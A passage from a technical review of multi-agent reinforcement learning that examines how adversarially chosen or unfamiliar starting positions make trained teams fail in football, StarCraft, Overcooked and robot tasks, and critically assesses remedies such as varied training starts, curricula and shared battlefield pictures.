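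Most checks in this literature test whether a start is winnable, not whether it would ever occur. Pang and colleagues required their altered starts to be valid and solvable. Kang and colleagues counted a failure only if a second, very reliable policy succeeded from the same start. The second policy's success is strong evidence that the start was winnable, but requiring it also discards real failures that both policies share. MADRID's reference policies provide similar evidence.

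A damaging start may never occur in ordinary play, and how much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. If the aim is to predict results in ordinary matches, such a start has probability zero and doesn't affect the average. It matters less that the start is unrealistic when the test is meant to show how a team copes with unusual positions. An odd start can also reveal a habit that harms the team in other situations. Researchers could check for this by looking for the same mistakes, such as passes to offside players, in recordings of full matches.

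Restricting the search makes the starts more realistic but can hide failures. Uesato and colleagues drew only from the training distribution, which rules out implausible starts but also every OOD one. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restricts the search less tightly, for single robots that follow written instructions. Its search changes the positions of objects, among other things, and then corrects any arrangement that no longer fits the task. For example, if the robot has to pick up the bowl next to the plate and the search has moved the two far apart, the correction moves them back together, changing as little as possible.

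Zhao and colleagues also assign a failure score of zero to any start from which all four attempts fail, because the task may be impossible from there. This can exclude some of the worst feasible starts. For example, if a robot succeeds 10% of the time from a given start, all four attempts will fail with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

### Noisy scores and lucky winners

Four repetitions give a rough estimate of regret. Suppose that TiZero and a reference policy are equally good from some start: each scores in 25% of episodes, concedes in 25% and gets no goal in the rest. The true regret is zero. The result of one episode has a variance of 0.5, so the standard error of the estimated regret is

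√(0.5/4 + 0.5/4) = 0.5

An estimate of 0.5 would therefore be unremarkable even though TiZero has no weakness there.

Keeping the highest estimate makes this worse. If MADRID tried 20 such configurations in one cell, the highest estimated regret would average about 0.9 by luck alone. MADRID doesn't replay stored configurations to correct their scores, so an overestimated one can also keep out a configuration that is actually more damaging.

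The regret and scoring rates for TiZero are probably too high, by an unknown amount, because the two searches with an archive keep the highest of many noisy scores. This affects the comparison between those two searches less, since both select scores in the same way. The search without an archive doesn't, so part of the gap between it and the other two may be due to luck. The recorded mistakes are better evidence than the scores, since an own goal is a mistake however often it happens.

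Replaying the stored configurations in new episodes would correct this, as it would for the worst start in a hand-written test. In the example above, 320 repetitions would reduce the standard error from 0.5 to about 0.06.

### How common are the failures?

Even accurate scores would not measure how often a team fails. MADRID filled an archive with starts from which TiZero did worse than weaker policies, yet TiZero did slightly better than those policies from random starts on the same pitch. The archive contains the worst starts the search could find, so the share of failures in it does not estimate the share in normal use.

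Uesato and colleagues show how a search can also produce such an estimate, as long as the researchers know how much more often it picks each start than the test distribution would. They weight each episode by

w(θ) = p(θ) / q(θ)

where p is the probability of the start under the test distribution and q its probability under the search. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed episodes, divided by the total number of episodes.

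As an invented example, suppose that risky starts make up 1% of the test distribution but the search picks them half the time. Each risky episode then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each ordinary one 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If 200 of 500 risky episodes fail and one of 500 ordinary episodes does, the raw failure rate is 20.1%, but the weighted estimate is

(200 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98) / 1,000 ≈ 0.6%

For the humanoid, this method needed 15,000 episodes to come within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 510,000. The method works only if the search has some chance of picking every start that can lead to failure. MADRID's archive doesn't include the probability of picking each start, so researchers who want a failure rate for TiZero would have to choose a test distribution and draw new starts from it.

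## Does training from more starting positions solve the problem?

Training from more starting positions solves part of the problem. Agents usually do better from positions within the range they trained on, but they can still fail outside it. They may also learn more slowly or win less often.

Adding a test's starting positions to training brings them within the support of the training distribution. How much this helps depends on which positions researchers add and whether the agents can learn from them.

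### Random starts for single robots

Some early evidence comes from simulated robots acting alone. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017) studied standard benchmark tasks in which every episode begins from nearly the same pose. A two-legged walker learned to walk well, but a small push made it fall and it couldn't get up. A swimming robot couldn't turn when its heading changed. The paper calls such policies "trajectory centric" because they work only in the narrow range of states the robot passes through in training.

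The researchers then started some of the walker's episodes with the robot lying on the ground, and gave the swimmer random headings. The walker learned to get up and the swimmer learned to turn, and the researchers concluded that diverse starts lead to policies that work in more situations. However, they also changed the rewards and the robots' mass or strength, and removed the rule that ended an episode after a fall, so the starts may not explain all of the improvement. Their main test pushed the robots for half a second or turned the swimmer by up to 90 degrees, so it measured recovery from a disturbance rather than performance from a new start.

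Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, measured the effect of new starts more directly. They drew each joint's starting angle at random from a fraction κ of its full range. With κ = 0 the robot always starts in almost the same pose, and with κ = 1 each joint can start anywhere in its range. The table gives average returns over ten training runs.

| Robot | κ in wide starts | Narrow training, narrow test | Narrow training, wide test | Wide training, wide test |
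|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 1 | 3,422 | 1,647 | 3,139 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 1 | 2,808 | 2,118 | 2,002 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.3 | 2,300 | 761 | 1,358 |
| Walker (two legs) | 0.3 | 2,459 | 644 | 2,359 |
| Walker (two legs) | 0.5 | 2,459 | 199 | 1,793 |
| Walker (two legs) | 1 | 2,459 | 10 | 585 |

These are the three scores needed to separate difficulty from unfamiliarity. For the walker with κ = 0.5, the narrowly trained policy's return falls by 2,260 on the wide starts. A policy trained on those starts scores 1,593 points more, so the wider training recovers about 70% of the loss. It recovers 94% with κ = 0.3 but only 23% with κ = 1. The remaining loss may occur because the widest starts are harder for any policy, or because the robot failed to learn them in the training it had.

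The HalfCheetah is an exception, since the narrowly trained policy scores slightly higher even from wide starts. Reda and colleagues suggest that the HalfCheetah and the Ant fall into a stable posture from almost any pose, so different starts soon lead to similar states. This explanation fits the HalfCheetah better than the Ant, whose narrowly trained policy loses half its return.

The table doesn't show how a robot trained from a wide range of starting positions scores when it starts from the original, narrow range. Without that score, we can't tell whether the wider training made the robot worse at its original task or the test was just harder.

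### What random starts cost a team

The best-known comparison for teams, the SMACv2 experiment by Ellis and colleagues, also tested each team only on the version of the game it had trained on, with or without random starts. MAPPO won nearly every episode without random starts and clearly fewer with them. The comparison covers three training runs of 10 million steps each and only one algorithm, because QMIX takes much longer to train.

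The win rate may be lower because some random starts are harder to win from, because the team needs more training, or because one policy cannot handle so many starts well. Insufficient training is a plausible cause because MAPPO's win rate was still rising at the end of training on several of the larger SMACv2 maps. To test whether training on more starts itself weakens a team, researchers could evaluate the teams trained on random starts from the fixed ones. If they also won nearly every episode there, the broader training would not have hurt their performance from the fixed starts.

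Adding some kinds of starting positions to training seems to do little harm to performance, since teams that trained on both SMACv2 layouts won about as often as teams that trained on one. But agents need enough information to tell one starting position from another. SMACv2 adds each agent's map coordinates and direction of view to its observations. Without the coordinates, an agent with nobody in sight might not know whether it was in the middle of the map or at the edge.

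Another reason for slow learning is that wide starts make the training updates noisier, according to *Divide-and-Conquer Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Let g be the change to the policy that one episode suggests. (In practice g is a long list of numbers, and the following applies to each of them.) Its variance has two parts:

Var(g) = E[ Var(g | s₀) ] + Var( E[g | s₀] )

The first part of the variance comes from randomness within episodes that begin from the same start. The second comes from differences between starts, and is zero if every episode begins in the same state. Suppose randomness contributes 1 and the differences between starts contribute 3. The total variance is then four times as large as with a fixed start, so training needs four times as many episodes for an equally precise update.

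*Divide-and-Conquer Reinforcement Learning* splits the starts into groups, trains a separate policy for each group and gradually merges the policies into one. Starts within a group are more alike than starts overall, which reduces the second part of the variance. The method is for single agents. With a team, the groups would need to reflect the whole arrangement of units, because moving one unit can change what its teammates should do.

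Random placement can also waste training on starting positions from which success is impossible. *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this problem for a walking exoskeleton that has to recover its balance after a push. Ideally, training would begin from every state in which recovery is possible, but identifying those states requires knowing the best policy. Many random poses lead to an unavoidable fall and teach the robot little. The researchers therefore used a planning program to generate standing, walking and turning motions, picked starting states from these and added a little random noise.

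A similar approach for a StarCraft team would start episodes from slightly altered moments of ordinary battles. This would avoid many absurd placements but also exclude unusual ones from which the team could win.

### Why add states from the middle of an episode?

A new opening position leads to new situations later in the episode, and the team needs practice in those too. The theory of Kakade and Langford shows why adding only the opening positions may not be enough. One version of their bound depends on the ratio

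d_best,test(s) / ρ_train(s)

where the numerator is the share of time that the best policy spends in state s when it begins from the test starts. The denominator is the probability that a training episode begins in s. If the best policy passes through a state where no training episode begins, the ratio is infinite and this version guarantees nothing.

Suppose a share λ of training episodes begins in states drawn from d_best,test. Then ρ_train(s) is at least λ · d_best,test(s) for every state s, so the ratio d_best,test(s) / ρ_train(s) is at most 1/λ. If 20% of episodes begin this way, the ratio is at most 5.

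Drawing states from the best policy requires already having that policy, and the guarantee applies to single agents that see the full state. Still, the calculation suggests collecting states from episodes that resemble the test and starting some training episodes from those states. Two research groups have tried this with teams of agents.

### Craft robots that get out of step

In *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small robot vehicles to build structures from blocks and folding ramps. Their method, Out of Distribution State Initialization (OODSI), addresses a difference between their fast training simulator and a slower, more realistic one.

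In the training simulator, all robots finish each action at the same moment. In reality, one robot may still be turning when another has already moved forward. Moving one block might take a second from a standstill but less for a robot already in motion. Each robot finishes its current action before accepting a new one, so the robots fall out of sync and reach arrangements that never occurred in training.

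OODSI has four steps:

1. Train the team in the fast simulator.
2. Run the trained team in the realistic simulator, or on physical robots, and record the states it reaches.
3. Add some of these states to the starting states for training.
4. Train the team again in the fast simulator.

In the experiments, Zhao and colleagues divided each of three recorded episodes into five equal segments and used the first state of each segment. That gives 15 states, although three of them are the beginnings of the episodes.

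They compared OODSI with ordinary PPO (the single-agent method on which MAPPO is based) and with a version that randomly replaced 30% of actions with a stop command, another way to prepare the robots for delays. In one task, the robots cooperated to build the letters "TPX". In the other, two teams competed to build a two-storey structure, with only enough material for one team to finish. The table gives success rates.

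| Training method | Letters, fast simulator | Letters, realistic simulator | Competition, fast simulator | Competition, realistic simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 96.9% | 46.7% | 72.8% | 43.3% |
| PPO with random stops | 90.0% | 50.0% | 73.3% | 46.7% |
| PPO with OODSI | 98.5% | 66.7% | 75.7% | 53.3% |
| PPO with both | 99.4% | 76.7% | 72.1% | 66.7% |

OODSI raised the success rate in the realistic simulator by 20 percentage points on the letters task and 10 on the competition task. It didn't lower the success rate in the fast simulator on either task, so these results give no sign that it reduces peak performance.

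The evidence for the gains is weak, because each rate comes from only three training runs with ten test episodes each. The 20-point gain is a difference between 20 and 14 successes out of 30. Even if chance variation between episodes were the only source of error, the standard error of that difference would be about 12.5 points. The gain from combining OODSI with random stops is more convincing, at 30 points on the letters with a standard error of about 12.

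The competition score adds together the win rates of both teams, so it measures how often either team finishes its structure, not how well a team does against a new opponent. All the success rates come from simulators, although the paper describes these results as a transfer from simulation to reality. The physical robots appear only in demonstrations, where they show some of the same tactics, such as blocking the other team.

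OODSI also needs access to the test environment before the final training. This is reasonable for robots, because engineers can run a few trials and then retrain. The method helps less if an enemy chooses a placement nobody has recorded. The robot experiment tested a change in timing, so it doesn't show how the robots would cope with a new layout at the start of an episode.

### Cooks who practise from one another's mistakes

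Stronger evidence that practice matters comes from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup in a small kitchen and share the reward for each delivery. Agents that train with a copy of themselves often do badly with a partner from another training run. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) asked in *OvercookedV2* whether this happens because the partners follow incompatible plans or because they lead each other into unfamiliar states, such as when one puts plates on a counter that the other has always found empty.

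They trained ten agents in the usual way and another ten with extra starting states. For the second group, they repeated the following steps ten times during training:

1. Let the ten agents play together in every pairing.
2. Save every tenth state from these episodes.
3. Train each agent with a copy of itself, beginning each episode from a random saved state.

Agents from different runs were paired only to generate states, so they couldn't develop a shared convention by training together. Both groups trained for the same total number of steps. The table gives average scores from the usual training before each arrow and from training with the extra starting states after it.

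| Kitchen | With own partner | With partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 → 259 | 257 → 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 → 277 | 278 → 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 → 269 | 96 → 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 → 200 | 138 → 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 → 184 | 59 → 140 |

In the three kitchens where agents had done poorly with new partners, training from more starting positions raised their scores with those partners by 55 to 102 points. The gap between scores with training partners and with new partners shrank from 61 points to 8 in Forced Coordination, but gaps of 71 points in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit remained, although Gessler and colleagues write that the gap nearly closed in all kitchens.

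Agents' scores with their own partners also rose in those last two kitchens. A wider range of starts can therefore improve peak performance, perhaps because it helps agents find better ways to play. One might expect the opposite from the SMACv2 results.

Because the amount of training and the training partner stayed the same, the improvement is good evidence that lack of practice caused much of the original failure. But the saved states came from the same ten agents that later played together in the test, so each agent had practised from states its test partners helped create. Pairing each agent with one from outside the group would be a stricter test.

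Overcooked has no enemy, and both cooks can see the whole kitchen. Its unfamiliar states arise during play, because of a new partner, whereas the difficulty on the StarCraft maps starts with where the units are placed. The Overcooked results make it more plausible that practice from more states would also help on the StarCraft maps, but they don't show how much. On the scouting map, the team could learn to search from such practice, but it would still have to find the enemy each time.

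### When more practice isn't enough

A guessing game in the same paper shows the kind of failure that more varied training can completely fix. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons, which lights one of 2N numbered bulbs. Bob can always tell which animal Alice saw from whether the bulb's number is odd or even. But if Alice always presses the same button during training, Bob sees only two of the bulbs and doesn't know what to do when a new partner lights another. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed random buttons got a perfect score with every partner.

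The rule connecting the bulbs to the animals never changes, so Bob only needs to see enough examples. More examples don't help in the same way when each team invents its own signals. To test this, Gessler and colleagues designed kitchens in which only one cook can see the recipe. A cook on one team might put an onion on the middle counter to signal one recipe, while a cook on another team uses the same signal for a different recipe.

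Extra starting states did much less in most of these kitchens. In one where a cook had to infer the recipe from a partner's choice of ingredients, the average score with new partners rose from 36 to 112. In a larger version it rose only from 40 to 60. In two kitchens where one cook could pay to reveal the recipe by pressing a button, the scores went from −55 to −17 and from −12 to −16. (Scores can be negative because wrong deliveries lose points.)

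In another kitchen, where the cooks had to work out each other's signals from whether a delivery succeeded, wider training improved the score with new partners from −30 to −12 but lowered the score with an agent's own partner from 194 to 137. The results also varied far more between runs, with a standard deviation of 82 instead of 12.

A team that trained together already knows its own signals, so a new placement may cause less trouble than a new partner. A new placement can still matter if the signals depend on position. For example, a scout that always flies left to report an enemy in the north can't give that signal if it starts at the left edge of the map. Training from that position helps only if the team learns a different signal.

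### Choosing starts by difficulty

Researchers can use a curriculum, which changes the distribution of starting positions as the agent improves, instead of drawing from the full range throughout training. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) starts single robots near the goal and gradually moves the starts further away.

"Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning" compares a curriculum that starts near the goal and gradually moves outward with uniform sampling, which draws starts from the full range throughout training. On two manipulation tasks, robots trained with uniform sampling reached the goal only about 10% and 2% of the time. None of them learned to reach it from distant starts, while robots trained with the curriculum succeeded from many of these. In a maze, some runs of uniform sampling produced policies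 that worked well from only one side of the goal. Including a start in the training distribution therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent learns to handle it.

A simple calculation shows why starts of medium difficulty can be the most useful. Suppose that a win earns 1, a loss earns 0, and the agent wins with probability p. If the learning method compares each result with the expected result p, a win counts as 1 − p and a loss as −p. The average square of this signal is

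p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variance of an episode's outcome, scored 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, is 0.25 when the agent wins half the time, but about 0.02 when it wins 2% of the time. At a 2% win rate, a batch of 50 episodes has a 36% chance of containing no wins, which leaves the agent with no example of how to succeed.

On the scouting map, a curriculum could begin with all ten ground units next to the enemy. Once they regularly attack together, some of them could start further away, and later the scout could also start away from the enemy. "Near the goal" is harder to define in an ordinary battle, since the enemy also moves and shoots. Training could start from late points in battles the team is about to win, but that requires examples of such battles.

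### Choosing starts by regret

The difficulty of a start doesn't show whether a team can still improve from it. A team may win only half its battles from a start because it plays badly, or because no team could do better. Regret, the gap between the team's result and the best achievable one, distinguishes these cases. MADRID's football search estimates regret using reference policies. A curriculum could do the same, but also use the estimates to choose training starts and then update the team.

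In this invented example, the estimated regret is the difference between the two win rates:

| Start | Team's win rate | Best reference policy's win rate | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 55% | 5 points |
| B | 10% | 80% | 70 points |
| C | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

A rule that selects starts of medium difficulty would select A, although the team isn't known to have much room for improvement there. A rule based on regret would select B. Neither rule would select C, which may be unwinnable or may be winnable but too hard for all of the reference policies.

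After the team trains on B, the researcher tests it from all three starts again. If it now wins 75% from B, its estimated regret there falls to 5 points, and other starts become equally good choices for training. The team's results from A may also have changed. A curriculum has to keep replaying old starts, or the team could forget how to play from them as it improves elsewhere.

A curriculum still covers only the starting positions it can generate. If its generator never produces starts with the scout and the enemy apart, the curriculum never scores them, however well its selection rule chooses among the others.

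### Crowds that start anywhere

Researchers who study very large groups look for a single policy that works from every initial distribution of agents. They use mean-field games, a mathematical model in which all agents are alike and each is too small to affect the population as a whole. An agent responds to its own state x and to the population distribution μ, which gives the share of agents in each state. Each agent tries to maximise its own reward, whereas the agents in a Dec-POMDP share one reward.

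Most work on these games assumes that the crowd always starts in the same arrangement. An agent then doesn't need to observe the crowd, because the time step already determines where everyone should be. This is similar to an open-loop policy, though the agent still reacts to its own position. If the crowd can start anywhere, the policy needs the population distribution as an input:

π(a | x, μ, n)

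where n is the time step. A master policy is a policy of this form that gives a Nash equilibrium from every initial distribution, meaning that no single agent could do better by switching to another policy. Researchers measure how far a policy falls short by its exploitability:

E(π) = max J(π′; μ^π) − J(π; μ^π)

Here μ^π is how the crowd moves when everyone follows π, J is one agent's total reward, and the maximum is over all alternative policies π′. An exploitability of zero means no agent can gain by changing its policy.

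In *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Wu, Laurière and colleagues trained one network from five initial distributions at once. In each round, they calculated how the crowd would move from each distribution and stored the resulting experience together in one memory. When this memory was too small, the network lost what it had learned from some of the distributions and performed worse.

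The researchers tested the policies on five other initial distributions. In two exploration tasks, the goal was for agents to spread evenly through one room or four connected rooms. In the beach-bar task, the goal was to be near a bar but away from crowds, and in the fourth task it was to be close to the population's average position. The table gives exploitability, so lower is better. The last column gives results for the same method without the crowd as an input.

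| Task | New method | Earlier master-policy method | New method without crowd input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One room | 78.2 | 84.8 | 163.4 |
| Four rooms | 60.0 | 72.7 | 159.7 |
| Beach bar | 22.1 | 40.1 | 61.7 |
| Average position | 8.2 | 22.8 | 0 |

In the first three tasks, exploitability was more than twice as high when the agents couldn't observe the crowd. Varied training is therefore much less useful if agents can't tell which situation they are in. In the fourth task, however, agents can all go to one fixed place, wherever they start. That simple policy works perfectly, while the policy that observes the crowd makes errors.

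Even the best method did worse on the new distributions than on those it had trained on. Wu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and too little variety in the training data. In a further experiment, they trained on 30 distributions, with ten concentrated at single points, ten bell-shaped and ten spread over random points. The original network, with two layers of 64 units, struggled to learn from all 30, so they used layers of 256 units. Broader training can therefore require a larger network as well as more experience.

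Wu and colleagues also added new agents partway through an episode. The group still spread out evenly when 200 agents joined a crowd of 500, but not when 2,500 joined. The new agents may have arrived too late to spread out, but the researchers also point out that every training crowd had started in one area and moved outwards. The network had not been trained on a large second group appearing elsewhere, so they suggest including such arrivals in training.

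## Does a shared picture of the battlefield help?

Training from more starting positions helps less when agents can't tell which situation they are in. Another remedy is to train each agent to build a common operating picture (COP), which is its estimate of the position and condition of all friendly and enemy units. Yu and colleagues tried this because they expected it to help teams cope with new starting positions, and Sur and colleagues because they expected it to make teams more resilient to changes in the enemy force.

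### How the agents build the picture

Agents can't simply pool what they see, because each one measures positions relative to itself. Suppose that the scout sees the enemy 4 units east and 2 north of itself, and a ground unit knows that the scout is 10 units west and 5 north of its own position. The ground unit can then work out where the enemy is:

(−10, 5) + (4, 2) = (−6, 7)

Even with an accurate report from the scout, a ground unit can't work out that the enemy is 6 units west and 7 north unless it knows where the scout is.

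The COP method trains neural networks to make such conversions. In the 2024 version, by Sur and colleagues, each agent goes through six steps:

1. **Encode the observation.** A network turns the agent's current observation and last action into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1, called z.
2. **Send it.** The agent sends z along with a second list, z_s, which summarises what it has learned from others. Teammates can then pass on information between agents that are out of contact.
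3. **Combine the messages.** An attention network calculates z_s = softmax(QKᵀ)V. It computes Q from the observation codes the agent received, and K and V from the summaries. The softmax turns the match between Q and K into positive weights that add up to 1, so better-matching summaries count for more. The agents can repeat this exchange several times within one time step.
4. **Track the state.** A recurrent network, which carries a memory h from one time step to the next, updates h with the new z_s. At the start of the episode, the method sets this memory from the known initial state: h₀ = W_init · s₀, where W_init is a learned matrix.
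5. **Decode the picture.** Another network turns h into an estimate of every unit's position, health and other attributes, centred on the agent.
6. **Choose an action.** The agent's QMIX network receives h as well as its own memory of past observations and actions.

The 2023 version, by Yu and colleagues, combines the messages with a different form of attention. It builds the picture from the agent's own decoded observation for the area within sight and from the tracked state for everything else.

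Training adjusts all these networks together to minimise a sum of four terms:

L = L_QMIX + L_state + L_obs + L_dead

L_QMIX is the ordinary QMIX training error. L_state is the difference between the decoded picture and the true state, averaged over agents. L_obs is the error in reconstructing the agent's observation and last action from z. (The 2023 version reconstructs only the observation and has no L_dead.)

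Sur and colleagues added the last term because the pictures kept showing dead units for a few time steps, an error they call hallucination. With H as a unit's true health and Ĥ as the predicted health,

L_dead = λ(1 − H)(H − Ĥ)²

They set λ to 3. If a dead unit (H = 0) appears in the picture at half health, the penalty is 3 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.75. The penalty is always zero for a unit at full health.

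Because the messages are used both to build the picture and to choose actions, training pushes them to describe the state as well as to help the team win, unlike the messages in TarMAC and NDQ. The COP method needs the true state throughout training but only the initial state during play.

### Results beside teams that receive the state

If the benefit comes from a better picture of the battlefield, agents that receive the true state should do at least as well as agents that have to estimate it. Each paper includes a version of QMIX that tests this without letting agents send messages. Yu and colleagues gave every agent the current state at each time step, and Sur and colleagues gave every agent only the initial state.

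The table gives win rates as rounded percentages, with the training win rate before each arrow and the results of Tests 1, 2 and 3 after it.

| Map | COP method | QMIX with the current state (2023) or initial state (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Scouting, 2023 | 98 → 96, 69, 71 | 97 → 94, 56, 60 |
| Scouting, 2024 | 99 → 99, 68, 78 | 99 → 98, 74, 85 |
| Reaper, 2023 | 88 → 78, 61, 20 | 87 → 78, 49, 16 |
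| Kiting, 2023 | 100 → 13, 96, 81 | 100 → 16, 75, 52 |
| Kiting, 2024 | 100 → 78, 54, 77 | 100 → 11, 74, 71 |
| TigerClaw, 2024 | 91 → 91, 86 | 91 → 89, 79 |

The 2023 COP method gets its best result on the scouting map. When the scout starts in the middle, the method's agents win 71.4% of episodes, compared with 43.2% for the best of the five methods without state information. It also does well on TigerClaw, where its performance holds steady in one test and drops five points in the other.

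On the kiting map, the COP team does worse than plain QMIX, the simplest method, which has neither messages nor a shared picture. In Test 1, the COP team wins 12.9% of games in the 2023 paper and 78% in the 2024 paper, compared with 63% and 87% for QMIX. In Test 2, the COP team's win rate falls from 96% in the 2023 paper to 54% in the 2024 paper. Its results differ between the papers about as much as the other teams' do, which suggests that the COP method doesn't reliably protect a team from an unlucky training run.

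In seven of nine tests, the 2023 COP team wins more often than the team given the current state, even though the second team has perfect information. Yu and colleagues suggest that learning to predict the state while learning to win produces a better internal representation. This is plausible, and the result is some evidence that the method does more than supply information. But the two versions also have different networks, and luck in training could explain some of the gap.

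### Do the headline claims hold?

Yu and colleagues write that their method has significantly higher win rates than the QMIX baselines and earlier methods in eight of the nine tests, but their tables show it in first place in five: all three scouting tests and two of the three Reaper tests. In the other Reaper test, it trails the team with the current state by 0.2 points, a gap that could be due to chance. It also trails at least one other method in every kiting test.

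The COP method wins more often than MASIA, NDQ and TarMAC in all nine tests, and more often than the attention version of QMIX in eight of them.

Sur and colleagues' overall average, which includes the training starts, is 0.837 for the COP method and 0.645 for TarMAC. Over the eight tests with new starts, the averages are:

| Method | Average over the eight tests | Tests in which it has the highest win rate |
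|---|---|---|
| COP method | 0.789 | 3 |
| QMIX with attention | 0.745 | 1 |
| QMIX with the initial state | 0.726 | 2 |
| Plain QMIX | 0.655 | 2 |
| TarMAC | 0.591 | 0 |

The COP method still has the highest average, but its lead over each of the next two methods depends on a single test. Without Test 1 of the kiting map, where QMIX with the initial state wins only 11%, that version averages 0.81 and the COP method 0.79. Without Test 3 of the scouting map, where QMIX with attention wins 25%, the attention version averages 0.82 and the COP method 0.79. An average over eight hand-picked tests isn't stable enough to rank methods this close together.

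The COP method has a much larger advantage over TarMAC, NDQ and MASIA, and beats all three in seven of the eight tests. The exception is Test 2 of the kiting map, where TarMAC has a win rate of 93% and the COP method 54%. However, none of the three receives the initial state.

### How much comes from knowing the initial state?

Yu and colleagues describe knowing the initial state as a key assumption that earlier work did not make. Sur and colleagues treat this assumption as optional and suggest that reconnaissance could reveal the enemy's positions.

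On the scouting map, this assumption removes most of the problem. The enemy mostly stays where it starts, so a team that knows the initial state doesn't need to search for it.

In the 2024 results, QMIX agents given the initial state outperform the COP method on the scouting map without ever communicating. They win 74% of episodes in Test 2 and 85% in Test 3, compared with 68% and 78% for COP. When Sur and colleagues cut the sight range during play from 9 to 3, QMIX with the initial state still won 98% of episodes from the usual starts, and COP won 92%.

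In the 2023 paper's message-dropping experiment, switching off all messages clearly hurt the COP team only on the kiting map, which fits the same explanation. Yu and colleagues explain that the enemy is mostly stationary on the other two maps, so the initial state supplies most of the information. The apparent benefit of a shared picture on those maps may therefore come largely from each agent remembering where the enemy started.

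Much shorter messages also work almost as well. Yu and colleagues trained teams on the scouting map with messages of different lengths:

| Numbers per message | Training | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| 8 | 97.5% | 96.2% | 66.3% | 69.1% |
| 16 | 97.0% | 96.2% | 60.9% | 73.3% |
| 32 | 98.1% | 96.7% | 70.0% | 70.7% |

They take this as a sign that the method compresses information well. It could equally mean that agents with the initial state need little from their teammates.

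In the 2024 paper, however, a team that exchanges messages once per time step wins only 33% of games on the scouting map, compared with 97% for a team that exchanges them three times. On the other two maps, the extra exchanges change the win rate by five points or less. If the team with one exchange had the initial state, lack of information probably doesn't explain its 33%, since QMIX wins 99% with the initial state and no messages. That team may have failed to learn in training.

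Neither paper reports a COP team trained without the initial state, or the earlier communication methods trained with it. Either comparison would show how much the picture itself contributes. The papers also don't test a wrong or outdated initial state, although reconnaissance reports can be either. An error in s₀ enters the memory h₀, and the agents would have to correct it from their observations and the messages they receive. On the scouting map, a report that places the enemy in the wrong corner could send all ten ground units there.

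### How accurate are the pictures?

Sur and colleagues report an error below 5% in their abstract, but their target is a mean squared error below 0.05 on a normalised scale. This is less strict than a 5% error, because the typical error is the square root of 0.05, about 0.22. Yu and colleagues translate a mean squared error of 0.05 into roughly 6 pixels, while a unit can see 9 pixels.

An estimate that is off by 6 is still accurate enough to direct units to the correct corner of a map. But 6 is also the standard shooting range, so in a kiting battle, an agent relying on that estimate couldn't tell whether an enemy was close enough to attack. However, agents can see nearby enemies for themselves, and the average error over all units doesn't show how large the error is for nearby enemies.

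The accuracy also varies by map. On the kiting map, the error rises noticeably as training continues, which Sur and colleagues attribute to a tradeoff between accuracy and the quality of the policy. In a TigerClaw example, the picture shows friendly units accurately but not the enemies beyond visual range. The COP team's good results on TigerClaw therefore probably don't come from accurate information about hidden enemies.

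Yu and colleagues found that win rates were higher in tests where the shared picture of the battlefield was more accurate. This fits the hypothesis that the picture helps, but an unfamiliar start can worsen both the picture and the play without one causing the other.

Jayalath, Morad and Prorok (2024), in *Generalising Multi-Agent Cooperation through Task-Agnostic Communication*, give a mathematical reason to expect some connection. If ŝ is the estimated state and V the value function of the policy, then

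| V(s) − V(ŝ) | ≤ K · | s − ŝ |

where K is the steepest rate at which V can change. A more accurate estimate therefore gives a tighter bound on the error in value. K may be very large in StarCraft, where small moves can matter a lot. The bound also doesn't show that V(s) is high. A team with a perfect picture of an unfamiliar start can still play it badly, as the QMIX team with the current state does on the scouting map.

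### When more information helps, and when it may not

Averaging the tests on each map makes the pattern clearer. The table gives average win rates from the new starts, as percentages.

| Map | COP method | QMIX with state information | QMIX with attention | Plain QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scouting, 2023 | 79 | 70 | 51 | 42 |
| Scouting, 2024 | 82 | 86 | 59 | 38 |
| Reaper, 2023 | 53 | 48 | 24 | 27 |
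| Kiting, 2023 | 63 | 48 | 59 | 82 |
| Kiting, 2024 | 70 | 52 | 86 | 84 |
| TigerClaw, 2024 | 89 | 84 | 80 | 79 |

On the scouting and Reaper maps, where the ground units have to find an enemy they can't see, state information raises plain QMIX's average by 21 to 48 points. On the kiting map, it lowers the average by more than 30 points in both papers. These kiting teams win every episode in training, so they have learned the task and fail only when the starting positions change.

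Both papers found this, with different teams and different kinds of state information, so a single unlucky run is an unlikely explanation. More likely, the extra information gives the policy more to overfit, although neither group tested this directly.

A simple calculation shows how it could happen. Suppose that the first layer of an agent's network computes

W₁ · o + W₂ · s₀ + b

where o is the observation and W₁, W₂ and b are learned. If every training episode begins from nearly the same initial state c, the term W₂ · c is nearly constant. It has the same effect as b, so training gives the network almost no evidence about how its actions should change with s₀. When the team starts from a different state c′, the layer's output shifts by

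W₂ · (c′ − c)

and this shift stays for the whole episode. The agent may then misplay even a situation that looks exactly like one from training. Plain QMIX has no such input. Its agents observe enemies relative to themselves, so a Stalker with a Zealot 5 units to its east observes much the same thing anywhere on the map.

The COP method has a similar weakness, because it sets its memory to W_init · s₀, where s₀ is the initial state. The danger is smaller on the scouting map, where the ground units start at random places and the enemy starts in any of four corners, so the networks can learn what different initial states mean. If this explanation is right, varying the starting positions on the kiting map during training should remove much of the harm.

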